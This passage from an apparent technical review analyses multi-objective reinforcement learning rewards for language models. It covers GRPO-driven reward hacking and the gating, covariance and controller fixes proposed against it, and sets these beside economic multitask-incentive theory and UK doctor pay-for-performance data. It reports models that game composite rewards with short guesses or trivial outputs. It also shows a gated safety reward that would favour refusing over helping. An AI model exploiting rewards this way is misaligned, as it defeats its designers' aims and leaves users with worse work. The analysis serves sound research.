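### Why a small weight doesn't help

Giving brevity a low weight, such as 0.1, does not reliably prevent this under GRPO, which gives even a lightly weighted term full influence when responses differ on nothing else, as with the correct answers that differed only in language. In the model, a low weight would work if training followed the average reward, because solving then wins whenever the ratio of brevity's weight to correctness's weight is below $\rho$.

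If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and only one is short, the short one gets an advantage of +2.65, whether the brevity term's weight is 0.5 or 0.001. Groups without a right answer are common when a model starts training on hard problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B failed all four attempts on 92 percent of the test problems.

This also means that a weight can be safe for one model but not for another. With the flawed term for negative answers, a weight of 0.1 did little harm to the 4B model, whose pass@4 was 0.616, compared with 0.040 for the 1.7B model. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and all led to the same collapse, although it came later with the smaller weights.

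Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found the same problem in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a model carries out tasks step by step. Completing a task earned 10 points. An extra term rewarded the model for getting better at predicting what it would observe next, and could change the total for an attempt by at most 0.1. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and by the end of all three runs the model completed no more than 1 percent of its tasks. Typically, it had learned to predict its observations almost perfectly but completed no tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to the level of training without the extra term.

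Removing the division doesn't always solve the problem. Li and colleagues tried it with equal weights on brevity and correctness, and the 4B model's pass@4 was still only 0.212. In the tool-calling experiment, removing the division stopped the model from learning the format at all. Without the division, a small weight stays small, which helps if the designer wants the term to have little influence, but not if the weight was too large to begin with or if the model still has to learn what the term rewards.

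### Choosing which term to trust

The gate that Li and colleagues propose, trust-anchored gating, multiplies the whole reward by the term that the designer trusts most:

$$r = r_{\text{trusted}} \times \frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k r_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The $r_k$ are the other terms, and each $\lambda_k$ sets how much its term adds. If correctness is the trusted term and the brevity term has a $\lambda$ of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long right answer 0.5 and a short right answer 1. In the two-behavior model, GRPO then always ends up solving, provided that solving sometimes works. The value of $\lambda$ mattered little in practice. For values between 0.25 and 4, the 1.7B model's accuracy stayed between 25.4 and 28.2 percent, compared with 11.9 percent for the equal sum and 31.0 percent for correctness alone.

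Correct answers need to earn some reward even when they are long. Li and colleagues also tested a rule that rewards only answers that are both correct and short, and the 4B model collapsed to nine-token guesses again. Under that rule, a model that needs 300 tokens to solve a problem gets no reward for solving it, while a short guess is occasionally correct and does get rewarded.

Even with the gate, the 4B model's pass@4 was about five points lower than with correctness alone. For the 1.7B model, 39 percent of responses were short and wrong, compared with about 7 percent for correctness alone. Most of them would probably have been wrong at any length, since accuracy fell by only three points. But the model had evidently become brief even on problems it got wrong, where short responses received no reward.

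A designer usually knows which term to trust. When it isn't obvious, the paper offers a test. It trains a separate copy of the model on each term alone for 300 steps, then measures how far each copy has moved from the original, using the KL distance per token on the copy's own responses. The term that moved the model least becomes the trusted one. The idea is that the original model almost never takes a shortcut, such as answering in nine tokens, so learning one moves the model far from the original.

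On Qwen3-4B, the brevity copy moved 4.18 units and the correctness copy 1.01. The test selects the term with the smaller distance, which was correctness in all eight combinations of model and added term. It has to measure distance on the new copy's responses, because the original model hardly ever writes a nine-token guess. On the original's responses, the distances were 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, so the test would have selected brevity.

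The test fails on saturated terms. If every response already satisfies a term, such as being in English, then training on that term alone gives every response an advantage of zero. The model doesn't change, so the test selects that term as the gate. But every response passes this gate, so the reward is still a plain sum of all the other terms.

### Why the two papers disagree

Liu and colleagues found that per-term normalization helps, while Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO, which also normalizes each term, collapses. The difference between the two methods probably isn't the reason. GDPO adds a final division across the batch, but this scales every advantage by the same factor, so in any single batch both methods push the model in the same direction. Li and colleagues didn't test GDPO itself. The two experiments differ much more in other ways:

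| | Liu and colleagues, 7B model | Li and colleagues, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 4,000 tokens | 200 tokens |
| Longest response allowed in training | 8,000 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Responses within the limit before training | 46% | 1% |
| Accuracy before training | 68% | 5% |
| Method that normalizes each term | GDPO | MO-GRPO |

A 4,000-token limit leaves a model room for a lot of reasoning. Once nearly all of its responses fit within the limit, they score about the same on the length term, and training can again favor good reasoning over bad. After a collapse to nine tokens, the responses also score about the same on length, but nearly all of them are guesses, and very few contain any reasoning that training could reinforce.

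The rarity of short answers may also have contributed. Per-term normalization favors the rarer kind of success, and before Li and colleagues trained the 4B model, it gave short answers less often than correct ones.

Their theory allows for both outcomes. The theorem about symmetric rules doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because per-term normalization can give different advantages to a correct but long response and a short but wrong one. They calculated that, with $\rho$ at 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO moves the model toward guessing if $\eta$ is below about 0.18. Above that, a model that mostly solves at the start keeps solving under MO-GRPO, but still drifts toward guessing under ordinary GRPO. So per-term normalization can help when the two terms are compatible enough, and a generous length limit makes them more compatible.

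Results from other models support this explanation, though not perfectly. Li and colleagues trained a 30B model with a limit of 512 tokens and a maximum of 4,096. With the equal sum, its responses collapsed to nine tokens early in training but then recovered, and it finished with 57.9 percent accuracy, compared with 70.8 percent for correctness alone and 66.3 percent for the gate. An 8B Llama model with a limit of only 128 tokens learned to reason within that limit and kept its accuracy above 55 percent with the equal sum, but the same model ended up guessing with MO-GRPO.

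Chance seems to matter as well. One of the other rules in the Llama test is mathematically equivalent to the equal sum, because it gives each response the same advantage as the sum does. The 8B model collapsed with that rule but not with the equal sum.

The rest of the training setup may also have protected NVIDIA's models. Liu and colleagues used settings from *DLER* (2025), an earlier NVIDIA paper, which include discarding groups that carry no training signal. *DLER* attributes the loss of accuracy under length penalties to poor optimization rather than to the penalties themselves, and reports shortening responses by more than 70 percent while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods. Training one model with GDPO at both 200 and 4,000 tokens would help separate these explanations.

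Gating improved results in both papers. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training models on one or a few processors, Verma (2026) also recommends gating on correctness once a model starts to exploit a sum of rewards. Verma lists GDPO among the ideas that failed.

### When no term deserves priority

Gating works in these experiments because a short wrong answer is useless. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs one primary term, and leave rewards with several primary terms or none to future work.

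Helpfulness and safety are difficult to combine, whichever is the trusted term. If helpfulness is trusted and $\lambda$ is 1, refusing to explain how to make a poison earns 0 because it isn't helpful, while a detailed explanation earns 0.5. If safety is trusted instead, the explanation earns 0, but a refusal always earns 0.5. On a difficult request, a real attempt might be safe 90 percent of the time, and only a tenth of the safe attempts might be helpful. An attempt would then earn 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.495, on average. Because the easier term is now the trusted one, the model would do slightly better by refusing.

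A gate also stops the other terms from affecting the reward when the trusted term fails. This is fine for brevity, since it hardly matters how long a wrong answer is. But if a designer gates safety on correctness, a dangerous wrong answer scores the same as a harmless one.

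## Can one predict which behavior will decline?

Li and colleagues' test for choosing a trusted term requires 300 training steps on each candidate. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) derive a prediction that needs no training, because it uses only responses the model already writes. They study cross-objective interference, in which training on a composite reward improves some terms and worsens others.

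### The covariance law

A small training step should improve a behavior if the responses that score well on it also tend to have high total rewards. If those responses tend to have low totals, the behavior should decline. In symbols,

$$\Delta \bar r_m \approx \eta \, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{Cov}(r_m, r)\right]$$

Here $\bar r_m$ is the model's average score on term $m$, $r$ is the total reward and $\eta$ is the step size. The covariance is over the model's own responses to one prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages it over prompts.

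The derivation starts from an idealized step that raises the average total as far as a KL penalty allows. Such a step multiplies the probability of each response $y$ by a factor proportional to $e^{\eta r(y)}$. For a small step, the new probability is approximately

$$p^+(y) \approx p(y)\left[1 + \eta\,(r(y) - \bar r)\right]$$

so a response gains probability in proportion to its lead over the average total, $\bar r$. Multiplying each response's change in probability by its score on term $m$ and adding up the results gives

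$$\eta \sum_y p(y)\, r_m(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r) = \eta \,\text{Cov}(r_m, r)$$

For a weighted sum of terms, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(r_m, r) = w_m \text{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \neq m} w_j \,\text{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

The first part is the term's own contribution, which is never negative if its weight is positive. The second part is the contribution of the other terms, and the behavior declines only if this part is negative and larger in magnitude than the first. Multiplying the whole expression by $w_m$ and dividing by the variance of the total gives the term's effective weight, so the law predicts a decline when the effective weight is negative.

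In GRPO, the advantage replaces the total reward. Dividing by the standard deviation can't change the sign of the covariance on any one prompt, but it gives more weight to prompts whose rewards vary little, which can change the sign of the average covariance across prompts.

### Two additions that fail together

Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, so accuracy has a variance of 0.25. A designer is considering two more yes-or-no terms, brevity and plain wording. Each has a covariance of −0.15 with accuracy, and all three weights are 1.

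| Reward | Accuracy's covariance with the total |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.25 |
| Accuracy and brevity | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 |
| Accuracy and plain wording | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 |
| All three | 0.25 − 0.15 − 0.15 = −0.05 |

With either addition, accuracy still improves, though more slowly. With both, it declines.

These covariances would arise if 20 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones were brief, and the same percentages were plainly worded. With the brevity term added, right answers average 1.2 points and wrong ones 0.8. With both terms added, right answers average 1.4 points and wrong ones 1.6. To make accuracy's covariance positive again, the designer could raise its weight above 1.2 or cut both other weights below 0.83.

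The additions can also strengthen each other. Because brevity and plain wording are both more common in wrong answers, they tend to occur together. If they are otherwise unrelated, their covariance is 0.09, and adding a reward for plain wording raises brevity's covariance with the total reward from 0.10 to 0.19.

A single added yes-or-no term can't fail this test if its weight is no higher than the weight on accuracy. With both weights set to 1, a right answer scores at least one point and a wrong answer at most one, so right answers can't have the lower average. Such terms will therefore all pass if they are tested one at a time.

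### Training on one term and on three

Lu and Jiang compared nine existing ways of combining terms. Five combine the scores, using either fixed weights or weights that change during training. The other four combine the parameter updates that each term would produce on its own. The experiments covered nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets, but not every model was tested on every dataset.

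In the main experiment, models trained on competition problems from MATH-500 with a reward made up of three equally weighted yes-or-no terms. Accuracy required the right final answer. Clarity required a marked final answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list or words like "first" and "then". Conciseness required a response shorter than the average length of all training responses so far, so the limit fell as responses became shorter.

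To find out whether accuracy suffered from the added terms or from reinforcement learning itself, Lu and Jiang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each term alone:

| Reward | Final accuracy | Accuracy lost since its peak | Final clarity | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.020 | – | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
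| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

These are averages of three runs, tested on 100 problems. The gap between 0.535 and 0.359 is several times the variation between runs, and most of it appeared late in training. Between steps 20 and 40, accuracy averaged 0.506 when it was the only reward term and 0.465 with all three terms, so the model trained on all three had learned to solve many problems and then lost some of that ability.

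Training on accuracy alone also brought clarity to 0.893, which left little for the clarity term to improve. Lu and Jiang didn't train a model on accuracy and just one other term, so we can't separate the effects of the two added terms. But the fall to 113 tokens suggests that the conciseness term caused most of the decline.

Changing how the terms were combined rarely helped. Lu and Jiang count a run as interference if one term improves while another falls from its peak by more than 15 percent of its range and by more than random variation would explain. On two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 18 of 20 runs met this definition, and accuracy was the term that fell in all 18. All 20 runs used a simpler algorithm related to GRPO that lacks GRPO's limits on each update. Repeating the experiment with GRPO itself produced nearly the same pattern.

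Code and summaries also got worse when the reward was an equal sum. As programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, the share that passed their tests fell from 56.5 to 42.4 percent. Summaries of news articles shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Their "faithfulness" score rose from 0.155 to 0.794, but it measured only how much of the summary's wording matched the reference, so a summary of a few matching words could score highly.

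Other models became more accurate and clearer as well as more concise. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, only the equal sum led to interference. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on one set of math problems and from 0.49 to 0.95 on another, while its responses shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650. But Ministral-8B's accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.51, and its responses shrank to about 100 tokens.

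### Declines that the law missed

Lu and Jiang checked the law by measuring covariances throughout training. These results are for the equal sum:

| Term | Average covariance | Prompts with negative covariance | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, instruction following | 0.0003 | 42% | Fell by 0.04 |
| Helpfulness, safety | −0.0001 | 29% | Rose from 0.390 to 0.717 |
| Tests passed, code | 0.0081 | 0% | Fell from 0.565 to 0.424 |
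| Coverage, summaries | 0.0004 | 2% | Fell from 0.241 to 0.054 |

The law concerns the average covariance, which was slightly positive in the first row. The paper still presents that row as a success because covariance was negative on so many prompts. In the second row, the average was slightly negative and the score rose. Both averages are so close to zero that their signs mean little.

The law fails more seriously on the declines in code and summaries, and on the late fall in math accuracy, where almost no prompts had a negative covariance. Lu and Jiang explain that the law describes only a single small step, but that can't be the whole reason, since a series of small improvements should add up to a larger one. In the code experiment, the reward had only two yes-or-no terms with equal weights, so the covariance could never have been negative.

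A more likely reason is that the idealized step adjusts the probability of each response separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every response, so reinforcing one short answer makes other short answers more likely, including on other problems.

The guessing and solving behaviors from the theory of multi-reward hacking show how this can mislead. Suppose a model guesses half the time and solves the other half. Guesses average 1.1 points and are right 10 percent of the time, while solutions average 1.01 points and are right 91 percent of the time. Across individual responses, accuracy has a covariance of about +0.07 with the total reward, because right guesses outscore wrong guesses and right solutions outscore wrong ones. But on a new problem, the model can't make only lucky guesses. It can only guess more or less often, and guessing has the higher average reward. If we replace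 each response's accuracy and total reward with the averages for its kind, the covariance is −0.018, which correctly predicts that accuracy will decline.

Memorization may also have contributed. Lu and Jiang measured covariance on the training problems and accuracy on different ones. A model that had memorized short answers to the training problems could keep scoring well there while losing the ability to solve new ones.

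Another common test didn't predict the decline either. It checks whether any two reward terms would update the model's parameters in opposite directions. In the three models Lu and Jiang checked, the updates mostly didn't conflict and became nearly unrelated as training went on.

### Why do models differ?

To explain why some models escaped interference, Lu and Jiang analyze the whole course of training. They derive an inequality of the form

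$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla V \rVert^2 \geq \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

where $V$ is the average total reward, $V^*$ is its maximum and $\nabla V$ is its gradient, which shows how strongly training pushes on the parameters. If $\mu$ is positive, the push can't fade until the total is close to its maximum. In their formula, $\mu$ is larger when the model already gives the best response a high probability, when that response has a high total reward, and when the updates from its individual tokens reinforce one another. A model that hardly ever writes an answer that is right, clear and short might therefore stall after learning only the easier terms.

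This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because its assumptions always make $\mu$ negative. They require every token's probability to be at least some amount $\varepsilon$ below 1. The odds of a best response with $L$ tokens are then at most $1/(L\varepsilon)$, and with odds that low, the positive part of the formula for $\mu$ is always smaller than the part subtracted from it. When $\mu$ is negative, the inequality holds for any model, so it can't be used to predict whether training will stall.

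Even a valid version of the formula would guarantee only a high total reward, which can rise while one term falls. Lu and Jiang acknowledge this, and also that some of the formula's quantities take too much computation for modern language models. So the difference between the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models still has no tested explanation.

### Raising the weight of a struggling term

Lu and Jiang also built a controller, COVER, that adjusts the weights during training. It tracks each term's covariance with the advantages, averaged over recent batches, and raises the term's weight whenever that average is below a target. COVER never lowers a weight, but a term's share shrinks when another term's weight grows.

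On MATH-500, the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model depended on accuracy's target:

| Target for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weights | Final accuracy | Accuracy lost since its peak | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 189 |

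Accuracy's covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, and targets within that range made little difference. COVER could not reach the higher targets, so it raised accuracy's weight at every step. A simple schedule of rising weights might have done as well. The best result was still 10 points below the result of training on accuracy alone.

Some evidence suggests that timing matters. In the instruction-following task, a model trained with COVER satisfied 71.4 percent of its instructions, while a model trained with weights fixed at COVER's averages satisfied 67.6 percent. But the fixed-weight model had a higher helpfulness score, 0.764 compared with 0.729, so neither was better overall.

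For code, COVER limited the fall in the pass rate to 9 percentage points instead of 14, with some loss of conciseness. For summaries, it didn't prevent the decline in coverage. Coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, when COVER had raised coverage's share of the weights only from 33 to 35 percent. By the end the share was 68 percent, but coverage was 0.053, almost the same as with the equal sum. Once a model writes only four-word summaries, there are few better examples for a higher weight on coverage to reinforce.

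High targets were also risky for a larger model. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but a target of 0.40 led to a loss of 0.493 in the first 210 steps, compared with 0.357 for the equal sum. In the GRPO runs, COVER only matched the equal sum, even on the models with interference.

### What a developer can measure

Before adding a term, a developer can sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and score them on every current and proposed term. The developer can then calculate the covariances between terms within each prompt, average them over prompts, and put the results in a small table. With this table and the formula for a weighted sum, the developer can check any set of weights and any combination of additions without training a model.

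A positive covariance can be misleading, so it would also help to compare kinds of response, such as short and long ones. If short responses receive higher total rewards but are less accurate, training may push the model toward them even though right answers receive higher total rewards than wrong ones overall.

Neither check can show where training will end up, because the covariances change as the model does. The example with brevity and plain wording illustrates this, assuming training could adjust each response separately. If the two terms are unrelated among right answers, 2 percent of all responses are right, brief and plainly worded. Accuracy first falls from 50 to 46.5 percent, then climbs toward 100 percent as those rare three-point answers become common. If no right answer is both brief and plainly worded, accuracy falls steadily toward 38 percent. In both cases, the covariance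 between accuracy and the total reward starts at −0.05. A developer should therefore also count how often the model satisfies all the terms at once.

A term's covariance can also change from positive to negative. In the guessing and solving theory, accuracy can rise while both behaviors replace worthless responses, then fall as guessing replaces solving. A shrinking covariance is hard to interpret because it may mean only that the term has stopped improving. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, accuracy's covariance averaged 0.057 while accuracy was rising and 0.009 after it had plateaued at a high level.

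During training, a developer can measure what each step actually did to the model. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change in any fixed property of the responses is exactly

$$\Delta \bar s = \text{Cov}(\omega, s), \qquad \omega(y) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

where $s$ is a response's score for the property and $\omega$ is the factor by which the step changed its probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Because $\omega$ comes from the trained model instead of from an assumption about the reward, it includes the side effects that the covariance law leaves out.

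They tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that answered arithmetic questions, each of which came with a suggested answer. They tracked how much wrong suggestions influenced the model's choices, on a scale where 1 means it always follows them. After 100 updates, the sum of the estimated changes was within 0.033 of the measured change in every training condition, averaged over three runs.

The equation requires the model that results from the step, so Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes, not forecast them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a behavior more common. A developer considering a new term could use a short trial run with frequent checkpoints to detect an early collapse like that of the summaries. Such a run could easily miss a slow decline like the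 one in math accuracy, which was still close to its single-term level at step 40.

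## What happens to qualities that no term rewards?

A developer can calculate covariances only for qualities that a person or a program scores. Many qualities never get a score, such as the clarity of a correct proof or a doctor's willingness to listen. Economists have long studied what happens to unmeasured work when an employer pays for the part it can measure. Their answer depends on whether doing more of the measured work makes the unmeasured work harder or easier.

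### Paying for one of two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses an American dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores as one of its main examples. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover.

Suppose a teacher spends $t_1$ hours a week preparing students for the test and $t_2$ hours teaching them to reason, which the school can't measure. The teacher's personal cost is

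$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + k\,t_1 t_2 - m(t_1 + t_2)$$

Here $m$ is the satisfaction the teacher gets from an hour of either task, so some teaching happens even without a bonus. The number $k$ describes how the tasks interact. An hour on one task makes an hour on the other more tiring if $k$ is positive and easier if it is negative, perhaps because the same preparation serves both.

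The school then pays a bonus of $b$ for each hour's worth of test results. The teacher adds hours to each task until the next one costs as much as it pays, so that

$$t_1 = \frac{m}{1+k} + \frac{b}{1-k^2}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{m}{1+k} - \frac{k\,b}{1-k^2}$$

The table shows the effect of a bonus of 1.5, with $m$ chosen so that the teacher starts with four hours of each task:

| How the tasks interact | Test preparation | Reasoning |
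|---|---|---|
| They compete ($k$ = 0.5) | 4 → 6 hours | 4 → 3 hours |
| They are independent ($k$ = 0) | 4 → 5.5 hours | 4 → 4 hours |
| They help each other ($k$ = −0.5) | 4 → 6 hours | 4 → 5 hours |

When the tasks compete, the teacher works longer in total but teaches less reasoning. Each extra hour of test preparation removes $k$ hours of reasoning, so the bonus does harm overall if an hour of reasoning is worth much more than an hour of test preparation.

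Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the bonus that is best for the school and the teacher together:

$$b^* = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the school of another hour on each task. $C_{12}$ measures how much more tiring one task becomes when the teacher works on the other, and $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring. The denominator lowers the bonus if the test is noisy (variance $\sigma^2$) and the teacher dislikes risk ($r$). With an exact test, the bonus in the example is $B_1 - kB_2$. If an hour of test preparation is worth 2 and an hour of reasoning is worth 3, the best bonus is 0.5 when the tasks compete and 3.5 when they help each other. If reasoning is worth 4 and the tasks compete, the best bonus is zero, even though the school measures test results perfectly and wants them to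 improve.

A more extreme case involves a home contractor who cares only about his total hours, not how he divides them. Without a bonus, he will divide them as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing on time, however small, each hour of careful work costs him money, and he stops doing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without careful work, the best contract is a fixed price. GRPO can also give a tiny reward term this much influence.

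Some real pay arrangements fit the theory. Fast-food franchisees, who owned the long-term value of their restaurants, paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties, so they had a strong incentive to sell. Managers of nearly identical restaurants owned by the chain typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this was because a sales bonus would have led those managers to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure.

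### A reward that leaves something out

Teachers stop when more work isn't worth the effort. An optimizer may keep going, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens if it does. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The designer cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The designer's overall satisfaction is $U(s)$, where $s$ lists the level of every attribute.
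- The reward covers only some of the attributes, and rises with each one it covers.
- The attributes compete for resources. A state is possible only if $C(s) \leq 0$, where $C$ rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute $i$ has a minimum, $b_i$.
- The system eventually pushes the reward as high as it can go.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves in its first theorem that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its minimum. If one weren't, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and increase the reward.

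That may be a price worth paying. The second theorem identifies when the loss can be as large as one likes. Pick any level of satisfaction, $u$, however low. If the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimizing the reward eventually brings $U$ down to $u$ or below. This holds for every incomplete reward exactly when the set

$$\{s : C(s) \leq 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \geq u\}$$

is compact for every $u$. Here that means bounded as well as closed, so any sufficiently large change in the world is either impossible or bad.

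Suppose the designer's satisfaction is $x + y$, the resource limit is $e^x + e^y \leq 2$, and the reward covers only $x$. Both attributes start at zero. Once the system raises $x$ to 0.6, $y$ can be at most −1.73. Raising $x$ by another 0.09 forces $y$ down to −5.07. The reward can never reach 0.70, but gaining its last few hundredths can lower $y$ by any amount. If the limit were $x + y \leq 0$ instead, a system that used all its resources could exchange one attribute for the other forever without changing the designer's satisfaction.

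The paper's own example is a service that recommends content. The designer wants advertising revenue, good engagement, diverse content and community well-being, and adds the four together. Their squares can sum to at most 100, and the reward covers only revenue and engagement. With starting values chosen for illustration, the totals develop like this:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Reward | Overall satisfaction |
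|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete reward helps at first, because the service had neglected revenue and engagement, but further optimization causes harm. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would not see the harm.

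This example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, though the paper says it does. A sum of squares also grows when an attribute falls below zero, so pushing diversity below zero would use resources instead of freeing them. Diversity therefore stops falling at zero, and satisfaction can rise overall if the service starts with unused resources. If all the numbers in the first row were 1, for example, satisfaction would rise from 4 to 14.1.

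A third theorem covers the stage in which an incomplete reward still helps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the satisfaction gained from giving it one more unit of resources, $\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} \big/ \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}$. If the reward covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, the system wastes no resources, and $U$ and $C$ have suitable curvature, a small enough increase in the reward also increases overall satisfaction. At the start of the example, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity 0.07. At the best point, all four attributes have a sensitivity of 0.1, and after that, resources would add more satisfaction if they went to the omitted attributes. The designer should then change the reward or stop optimizing. The paper's other remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is difficult if nobody has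 listed them. A KL penalty is a rough substitute, since it limits change without regard to which changes matter.

The theorem is pessimistic because of its assumption about resources. Since $C$ rises with every attribute, improving an omitted attribute can only make the rewarded ones harder to improve. This rules out the third row of the teaching example, where practice at one task makes the other easier. We therefore need evidence to tell whether the theorem applies to a particular quality.

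*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that even careful engineers will inevitably leave things out of a reward. Employment contracts leave things out too, but employees also consider what their community thinks is wrong. A language model would have to learn something similar in training.

### Paying British doctors by points

In April 2004, Britain's National Health Service began paying general practices, the offices of family doctors, through the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). The original version had more than 150 indicators, each worth points. According to *How do individuals' health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply of health care?*, care for specific illnesses carried up to 550 points. Each point was worth £75 to an average practice in the first year and £125 in the second, so the practice could earn up to £68,750 for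 this care in the second year. The scheme accounted for 20 to 25 percent of practices' income, far more than the 2 percent that Medicare withholds from hospitals.

*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) tracked rewarded and unrewarded care from 2001 to 2007. Quality improved substantially on every indicator, but Doran and colleagues concluded that the gains from the incentives seemed to come with "small detrimental effects" on unrewarded care.

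Both statements can be true because the second compares care with its earlier trend. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, put these results beside those of other studies. The table gives the median difference from the earlier trend, in percentage points, after one year and after three:

| Type of indicator | Reward introduced | Never rewarded | Reward withdrawn |
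|---|---|---|---|
| All | +6.1, then +0.7 | 0.0, then −1.9 | −10.7, then −12.8 |
| Simple tasks, such as taking blood pressure | +5.8, then +0.6 | +0.3, then −4.3 | −16.0, then −18.0 |
| Complex tasks, such as screening diabetics' eyes | +24.3, then +10.1 | – | −36.6, then −46.1 |
| Patients' results, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6, then −0.7 | – | −8.0, then −12.7 |
| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.8, then +3.2 | −0.1, then −0.2 | −3.2, then −2.8 |

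The middle column covers the 19 unrewarded indicators from Doran and colleagues. After one year they were exactly on trend. After three years, simple tasks had fallen 4.3 points behind trend, while treatments had hardly changed. One explanation is that simple tasks compete for consultation time, as in the teaching example, whereas continuing a drug the patient already takes needs little extra time.

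The comparison assumes, perhaps wrongly, that care would otherwise have kept improving at the same pace. Rewarded indicators were often already near 100 percent, where improvement has to slow, and some unrewarded ones may have slowed for the same reason. The 19 indicators also come from a single study, so there is much less evidence for neglect than for the first-year gains.

Other findings are consistent with this. In a survey, patients reported seeing the same doctor slightly less consistently after QOF began. Ho and colleagues also cite studies in which patients with rewarded conditions visited their practices more often while the total number of consultations didn't change. If both were true of the same practices, other patients must have had fewer appointments. In interviews, many staff said that the focus on indicators left less attention for unrewarded care and for patients' own concerns.

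### When unrewarded care improved too

The same review found "halo effects", in which care also improved for people the incentive didn't cover. QOF paid practices to record risk factors and give advice on quitting smoking for patients with certain conditions. Some studies found that practices then did more of both for other patients, and in one study people also smoked fewer cigarettes.

These improvements involved the same activity with different patients. Once a practice has set up its computer to prompt for smoking status, or its nurses are used to asking, extending the routine to everyone takes little extra effort, which corresponds to a negative $k$ in the model. A different activity that needs the same ten minutes has a positive $k$, and is where one would expect neglect.

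Results were mixed for outcomes less directly tied to the indicators. For conditions in QOF, hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent fell by 2.7 percent relative to unrelated admissions in the first year and by 7.7 percent by the third, although other policies changed in the same period. Deaths from those conditions fell no faster than expected from a comparison with other countries.

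*Can You Get What You Pay For?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2010) compared the published performance of medical groups before and after a large incentive program in California, using a control group. It examined both rewarded and unrewarded care and found no major improvement in quality and no notable disruption. This is what the teaching model predicts for a weak incentive. The teacher loses $k$ hours of reasoning for each hour gained in test preparation, so a bonus that adds little test preparation should take little time away from reasoning.

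### Taking the reward away

Withdrawing an incentive turns a rewarded quality into an unrewarded one, and Britain has done this on a large scale with the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), a primary care payment scheme. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) used medical records from 2010 to 2017 to follow 12 indicators that lost their QOF incentives in 2014 and six that kept them. Scotland dropped the entire scheme in 2016. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland's 979 practices with 7,921 in England, where the scheme continued.

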